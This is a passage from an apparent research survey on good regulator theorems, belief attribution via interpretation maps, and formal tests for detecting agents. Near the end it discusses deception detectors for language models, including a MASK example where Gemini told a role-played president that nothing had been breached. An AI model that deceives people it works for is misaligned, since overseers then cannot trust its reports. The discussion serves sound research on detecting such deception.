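From G the observer reads off a norm in the same way: φ(x) is the set of environment states that would be satisfactory when the agent is in x. Now take the actual environment e as the attributed model. If the agent believes that y lies in a set B, takes action a and receives s, correct reasoning leaves it with

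update(B, a, s) = { y′ : e(y, a) = (y′, s) for some y in B }

The belief map is consistent if update(ψ(x), ω(x), s) is contained in ψ(f(x, s)) for every x and s. Any extra elements of ψ(f(x, s)) count as forgetting.

The theorem is that R is a regulating set for G exactly when ψ is consistent, ψ(x) is non-empty for at least one x, and ψ(x) is contained in φ(x) for every x. In other words, the agent has coherent beliefs, and according to them its goal is always met. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

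1. The system never leaves R if and only if, for every (x, y) in R, the next pair (f(x, s), y′) is also in R. In terms of ψ, whenever y is in ψ(x), y′ is in ψ(f(x, s)). Collecting all the y′ that can follow from a given x and s turns this into the consistency condition.
2. R is non-empty if and only if some ψ(x) is non-empty.
3. R lies inside G if and only if ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x.

A simple thermostat illustrates these beliefs. The room has four possible temperatures, 1 to 4, and the comfortable range is {2, 3}. The temperature rises by 1 when the heater is on and falls by 1 when it is off, except that it cannot go above 4 or below 1. After each change, the sensor reads "hot" at 3 or above and "cold" otherwise. A hot reading switches the heater off, and a cold reading switches it on.

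If the heater is on at 2, the temperature rises to 3, the sensor reads hot and the heater goes off. The temperature then falls to 2, the sensor reads cold and the heater comes back on. So {(on, 2), (off, 3)} is a regulating set. It is the only one, since (on, 3) leads to 4 and (off, 2) leads to 1. The observer therefore interprets "on" as the belief that the temperature is 2 and "off" as the belief that it is 3. The updating is also correct, because an agent that believes the temperature is 2 and turns the heater on should expect 3 and a hot reading, and after a hot reading the thermostat is in the state that stands for 3.

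These beliefs can still be wrong if the system starts outside R. If the heater is on at 3, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 2. The temperature goes to 4 and then back to 3 with the heater off, and from then on the beliefs are true.

### Doorstops, timers and the thermostat objection

Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show that the model their theorem guarantees can be trivial. A doorstop has one state, one action and one possible input, and it does its job by staying where it is. Its belief is always the whole of R: "the door is somewhere in the regulating set, and will still be there next time". At the other extreme they place a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would change as the case progressed. The apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby, such as simple robots whose sensors drive their motors directly, lie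 in between. All of them have a model in the paper's sense, though perhaps not one worth mentioning. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model.

A commenter on Harwood's post objected to the whole tradition on the grounds that a room thermostat regulates "without modelling or learning anything". The commenter added that the theorem leaves out time, feedback and any target value. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model, of interest for agent foundations rather than for building thermostats, and that low entropy is often necessary but not sufficient for reaching a goal.

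The commenter's objection to the entropy criterion is correct. The working thermostat leaves the room at 2 half the time and at 3 the other half, so the temperature has one bit of entropy. A heater stuck on drives the room to 4 and holds it there, so the temperature has zero entropy. The stuck heater is therefore the better regulator by Conant and Ashby's measure.

Virgo's version includes time, feedback and a target, and it covers the thermostat. On this version, as on the commenter's view, the device needs no separate part that models the room. The commenter could still reply that attributing beliefs to the thermostat adds nothing, since an engineer who has checked that the room stays between 2 and 3 already knows everything in ψ. This seems correct for a thermostat, because the belief map contains the same information as the regulating set, arranged by internal state. Any gain in understanding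 has to come from cases like the detective, which the paper distinguishes only by an informal notion of being "intertwined" with the environment.

A timer could replace the thermostat, switching the heater alternately on and off and ignoring the sensor. If the heater starts on with the room at 2, the timer has the same regulating set as the thermostat, and so the same attributed beliefs, though it takes in no information. The two differ only after a bad start. If the heater starts on with the room at 3, the timer moves the room between 3 and 4 forever, whereas the thermostat recovers from any start within two steps. This difference doesn't affect whether the timer is a good regulator, because the definition requires only one regulating set. The attributed beliefs show that the heater and the room are synchronized, but not whether sensing keeps them synchronized.

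### Being a model and having one

The timer resembles the controllers of the *internal model principle*, a family of results in control theory according to which a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. In the version that Baltieri and colleagues examine, the whole system must end up in the target states from any start, and once it is there the controller must run without using its input. The controller's states then form a simplified copy of the whole system. A map μ takes each state of the whole system to a controller state, and advancing the system and then applying μ gives the same result as applying μ and then advancing the controller. With the timer, the room goes 2, 3, 2, 3 while the heater goes on, off, on, off.

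This is *being* a model, as Conant and Ashby meant it, and Baltieri and colleagues show that it implies *having* one. Running μ backwards gives, for each controller state, the set of system states it could stand for. They prove that these sets update consistently as beliefs if the attributed model ignores the distinctions between states that μ ignores. These beliefs are of a narrow kind, because they never depend on observations and never overlap. The assumptions are also demanding. A controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error does not satisfy them. And to conclude that the controller models only its environment, rather than the whole system including itself, one must assume that the state of the environment fixes the state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to motivate. The 2025 theorem on regulators needs none of these assumptions,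 and it does not require the controller to fully observe what it controls.

### Which of these are selection theorems

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposes a research programme built on results of a particular kind. A selection theorem tells us something about what kind of agent will arise when some process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, selects for good performance across a broad class of environments. It might concern the form of the agent's goals, or whether it has a world model. If an AI developer trains only for performance, such a theorem would describe the result in advance. The good regulator theorems differ in how close they come to this:

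| Theorem | Success | What the regulator sees | The "model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | Lowest entropy | The full state y | An action that is a function of y |
| Wentworth, one stage | Highest expected utility | An observation s | An action that is a function of the posterior |
| Wentworth, two stages | Highest expected utility with least memory | s first, the task later | A memory equivalent to the posterior |
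| Virgo and colleagues | Staying in the good set | Sensor values over time | Beliefs that an observer can attribute |

The first three count as selection theorems, at least loosely. None describes a process of selection, but *Selection Theorems* accepts results that only show one kind of strategy losing to another, because we would then expect the better one to be selected. The two-stage version is the most informative because it concerns memory as well as behaviour.

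Virgo's theorem takes a regulator and an environment as given and describes what an observer may attribute to the regulator, so it isn't a selection theorem on its own. It refers to internal states, so an observer who knows only the system's inputs and outputs can't apply it directly. But its only constraint on those states is that regulation succeeds. Whatever the mechanism, the observer can group the environment's states by the internal states that accompany them.

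Combined with a particular task, however, the theorem can yield the kind of conclusion Wentworth wants. Suppose a deterministic machine, with any number of internal states, keeps the four-temperature room between 2 and 3. If a state that turns the heater on could occur when the temperature is 3, the room would go to 4. So every "on" state that occurs during regulation carries the belief {2}, and likewise every "off" state carries {3}. A successful regulator of this room is therefore never uncertain about the temperature. Holding a door open doesn't require such certainty. The requirement comes from the environment and the good set, and the theorem expresses it in terms of belief. The conclusion is still modest here, since the timer satisfies it too.

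### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reach a much stronger conclusion by assuming a much more competent agent. The agent fully observes its environment, receives a goal as an input, and must do nearly as well as possible on a large family of goals, each a sequence of up to n subgoals. The researchers prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can recover the environment's transition probabilities.

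Suppose one wants to know the probability P that an action a, taken in state y, leads to some state y*. One offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try a in y a total of n times. The first goal succeeds if y* follows at most r times, and the second if it follows more than r times. A capable agent commits to the likelier of the two, and its first move shows which. As r rises from 0 to n, the choice flips near the median number of successes, which is close to nP. If the flip comes at about 30 out of 100, P is about 0.3. For an agent that fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible one, in the sense that its success probability is at least 1 − δ times the maximum, the error is at most

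√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, n = 201 and no failures of this kind, that is 0.05. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee puts no limit on the error. The average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The recovered model is accurate by construction, whereas a belief map implies nothing about accuracy unless the attributed model is the true environment. The ambiguity between beliefs and goals also disappears, because the experimenter supplies the goals. If one assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. An observer in Virgo's framework would want something close to this, but the procedure requires an agent that accepts many goals, and a thermostat has only one. Richens and colleagues also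 prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from agents that are optimal only at goals one step ahead. Their result is behavioural, like the one-stage theorems. It shows that the policy contains the information, but the agent may not use it to plan.

An optimal policy carries information about the environment even when it serves only one objective. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate this information as n log m bits, where n is here the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. The figure measures how much an outsider learns about the environment when told which policy is optimal, and they say that it does not address the agent's structure.

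Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it cannot see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends their approach to that case and to randomised policies. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes up the question of memory, in what amounts to a more robust relative of Wentworth's two-stage theorem. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Suppose its memory merges two histories that call for opposite bets, each with a chance of winning of at least 1/2 + γ. The agent must bet alike in both cases, so it does badly in at least one. If such conflicts make up a fraction q of the tests, its average shortfall from the best possible success rate is at least

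q × 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

With γ = 0.25 and q = 0.3, the shortfall is at least 10 per cent. An agent with a smaller shortfall must be merging those histories less often. The argument does not assume perfect play or a penalty for storage, but it covers only the distinctions that the tests probe. Bets at varying odds reveal the agent's probabilities, but Nayebi proves that bets at even odds do not, for the same reason that the umbrella rule does not distinguish a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.6.

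All these results assume a system that already performs well. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, criticise the work on interpretation maps for this. They call it primarily descriptive because it assumes a successful regulator and doesn't explain how one comes to exist. That is a fair description of Virgo's theorem. Selection theorems partly address the gap by describing what a search for performance would favour, but they don't establish whether evolution or training actually finds it. Horibe and Suzuki propose instead that living systems compress their own microscopic states into a few large-scale variables, which in turn constrain the microscopic dynamics. Their examples include bacteria that respond to rising temperature by suppressing respiration genes before oxygen runs out, and that can evolve to weaken this link when warming is no longer followed by a loss of oxygen.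 They offer this loop as a hypothesis about where regulation comes from and do not prove that it would produce a regulating set.

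## Detecting agents in AI systems, and the reception among alignment researchers

An engineer who wanted to use Virgo's definitions to test an AI system for agency would first have to draw a boundary around it. The definitions start from a machine with known states, inputs and outputs, and include no method for identifying one in the world. For a chatbot that uses tools, the machine could be the neural network alone, the network plus the notes it writes to itself, or the whole service with its files and search engine. Each choice gives different internal states, and so different candidates for beliefs.

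### What a detector would search for

Once the engineer has chosen a boundary and knows the update rule, the detector would search for an attributed model κ and an interpretation map ψ under which the beliefs update correctly. To find goals, it would also need a reward function under which every output is optimal. This search always succeeds for a deterministic machine, because every such machine solves some POMDP, so the engineer learns nothing from success alone. A useful detector would need a way to rank interpretations, which the definitions do not provide.

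The search is also far too large. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that reads up to 100,000 of them at a time can receive about 10^500,000 texts, and nothing limits the hidden states an observer may posit. In a noisy machine, only trivial interpretations may satisfy the exact equation.

Checking a proposed interpretation is much easier than finding one. A single transition that leads to the wrong posterior refutes a proposed ψ and κ, although no sample of successful transitions proves them right. The definitions may therefore be more useful for testing interpretations than for finding them.

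One line of experiments on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, comes close to this. It uses computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew mostly out of chaos theory and information theory, as Paul Riechers explains in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Shai (2024) reports in *Building the science of predictive systems for AI safety* that transformers trained to predict the next token encode beliefs about the hidden state of the process that generated their data. These beliefs are a linear function of the network's internal activity, even when the set of possible beliefs forms a fractal. This function is an especially simple interpretation map, and it would satisfy the consistency equation if the fit were perfect. But computing the correct beliefs requires knowing the process that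 generated the data, and nobody knows that process for the text on the internet.

### Agent or device

Researchers who want a definite answer have to restrict the search. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" description is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes the best action for it. Let G be the average probability of the observed actions under the agent descriptions, and D their average probability under the device descriptions. If the two kinds start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

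P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only possible goals are reaching one of the balloons. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. Running in circles and turning at walls both counted as device behaviour.

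These verdicts depend heavily on the list of goals. With the original four, 25 steps of circling overwhelmingly favour "device". Suppose we add a fifth goal, with the same weight as the others, that rewards the triangle for each further step around its circle. Under the paper's formulas, the same 25 steps then favour "agent" by about 500,000 to one. The experiments include no such goal, but the general definition permits it because a reward may depend on the whole history.

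This practical test illustrates the specification theorem. McGregor and colleagues note that the method assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start.

Orseau and colleagues saw part of this problem. For more general use, they suggest giving each description a weight that halves with every additional bit of its length, so that contrived goals count for little. They warn that everything may still look like an agent if the weighting penalises device descriptions for computing time but ignores the planning in agent descriptions, and they propose a heavier penalty on goals to compensate. Such a rule would supply the ranking that Virgo's framework lacks. It would favour "it wants to win at Go" over a list of the millions of parameters in a Go-playing network. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally short, so whether it counts as an agent would depend on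 details of the weighting. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method could count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the method considers only what a system actually does. On their definition, a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

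Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters put the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left.

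Further experiments show what the mouse wants. The experimenters can make the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. They can also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its movement. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been adapting because of what its choice would cause.

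Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every goal. The experimenters must be able to change how each variable depends on the others in any way they like, and any agent in the system must find out about each change and respond optimally. These assumptions remove the ambiguity between beliefs and goals, because the agent's beliefs are correct by assumption and only its goals remain unknown. Orseau and colleagues also take the environment as known in their experiments, but they list the possible goals in advance. Virgo and McGregor assume neither a known environment nor a list of possible goals, so their definitions are very general but can't give a definite answer.

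Under Kenton's definition, a thermostat is not an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the heater started to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers together are one. A policy learned by reinforcement learning also doesn't adapt once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as the agent, not the policy it produces.

Language models don't fit this division well. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but if a user tells a model that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, the model may stop using it. That looks like adaptation in Kenton's sense. A commenter on the LessWrong summary of *Discovering Agents* raised a related difficulty. The method separates the events of a single episode from the lasting mechanisms behind them, but an agent that can reflect may change its policy in response to one event. McGregor's framework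 avoids this problem because its policies already include the response to every possible input.

### Beliefs and goals in language models

The ambiguity between beliefs and goals matters in practice for deception detectors, tools meant to reveal when an AI system is deliberately misleading people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet test these tools properly, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Whether a false statement is deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals.

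Smith and colleagues, like Dennett, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does. An observer can often infer a system's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. Biologists can safely assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and so infer its beliefs from its actions. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. Its beliefs and goals are both unknown, so they call the attribution "very underdetermined".

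Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure. It may have believed the scene was real and wanted to hide the breach, or believed it was fiction and wanted to write it well. The reply also described the agent's posture and racing pulse, which suggests fiction, and the model almost always dropped its character on MASK prompts when told to stop role-playing. In another experiment, the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini kept saying so under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself, in which case it was not lying.

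This closely resembles the robot that turns left either to reach an apple or to avoid one. In both cases, a change in the attributed belief can compensate for a change in the attributed goal. Smith and colleagues cite neither Virgo nor McGregor, so the connection is an inference.

The formal results also suggest that the problem is worse than Smith and colleagues acknowledge. They expect some harmless vagueness, as when someone believes they left a keycard at home but has no definite belief about which room it is in. In McGregor's framework, very different beliefs and goals can fit the same policy, even though the policy specifies the answer to every follow-up question. More questioning therefore helps only if the questioner already prefers simple explanations or knows something about the goals. Giving the model a goal, as Richens and colleagues do with their agents, doesn't solve this, because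 a deception detector is supposed to find out, among other things, whether the model has really adopted that goal.

Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to open a line for another, without any internal feature that represents them, because each attack can emerge from the program's search through possible moves. Deception could work the same way. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a classifier trained on a network's internal activity, but a simple probe can find only what the network encodes in a simple form. An interpretation map may be any function of the whole internal state, however complicated, so a system can have a consistent interpretation that no simple probe would find.

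### Whether an attribution holds in new situations

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has made a more basic objection to relying on the intentional stance. Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI predict that a system will do something new once people deploy it, usually on the grounds that it is an agent with the wrong goal. If calling it an agent only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, the evidence that it is an agent comes from situations in which no catastrophe happened. One still needs a reason to expect the stance to keep working when it predicts human extinction. Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency, but thinks arguments about risk need another foundation, such as details of the mechanism, observed trends, or knowledge of what kinds of system training tends to produce.

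Another participant replied that one could accept only attributions that still predict the system's behaviour well in unfamiliar situations. Finding such attributions would take further assumptions about the system's architecture and training. On this view, those assumptions explain why the intentional stance generalises, while the stance still defines what an agent is. This reply preserves the definition, but Shah's main point still holds because the reasons to expect a particular behaviour come from the added assumptions.

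McGregor's behavioural framework does not avoid the objection. It assumes that the theorist knows the system's whole policy, and so already knows what the system would do in any situation. A theorist who has only a finite record of behaviour can construct different goals that fit the record equally well but imply different future behaviour.

Interpretations of internal states do better. The consistency equation applies to every state of the machine and every input that the attributed beliefs allow, and it doesn't involve the actual environment. If a machine solves a POMDP in Biehl and Virgo's sense, it will keep acting as that problem prescribes wherever it is placed. An observer could predict its behaviour in a new environment by solving the problem, which might be much easier than simulating the machine.

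However, the guarantee no longer holds once the machine receives an input that its attributed beliefs had ruled out, which is most likely in unfamiliar surroundings. The observer also has to know the machine's dynamics to establish the guarantee. Detailed knowledge of the mechanism is one of the things Shah asks for, so an interpretation could help turn that knowledge into predictions but could not replace it.

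### Who has used the work

Alignment researchers have made little direct use of Virgo's work. Their clearest involvement has been to support the two 2025 papers on the intentional stance. Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, gave both papers financial and technical support. McGregor had a scholarship from the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague. The John Templeton Foundation, which is not an AI safety organisation, funded Virgo's part. Biehl's project for ARIA is the most explicit attempt to apply the ideas to AI safety.

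McGregor's programme already had a connection with DeepMind when Virgo joined the programme. *Agents and Devices* grew out of a workshop on agency that McGregor organised in 2016, and two of its three authors worked at DeepMind.

Other alignment researchers work on the same problems from different starting points. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Prague group, says in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that agents are systems with a short and efficient description in intentional terms. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" is far shorter than a physical description of the cat. Kulveit also wants a mathematics of agents made up of other agents that could express, for example, that a company wants its employees to be more loyal. McGregor and colleagues are particularly interested in studying interacting systems in future work, but so far they treat a single agent and its environment.

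Kenton's definition has spread more widely. About two dozen other posts and comments link to its LessWrong summary, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on it. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier accounts of agency, including Orseau's, but not the interpretation maps that Virgo, Biehl and McGregor had published the year before. Kenton's definition may have attracted wider interest partly because it comes with experiments that people can carry out, at least in simulations.

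In May 2026 a LessWrong user asked for formal definitions of agency that could identify agents automatically, and named two papers as promising starting points. One was a 2016 paper by Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani that predates the work on interpretation maps. It is about how to identify an agent that moves and exchanges material with its surroundings, which is part of the boundary problem that the later definitions do not solve.

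Virgo's own views on AI risk are harder to establish. The more accessible of the two 2025 papers mentions current AI only to note the dispute over whether large language models are agents. It takes no position on AI risk or alignment, and its funding is not evidence of Virgo's views on either.
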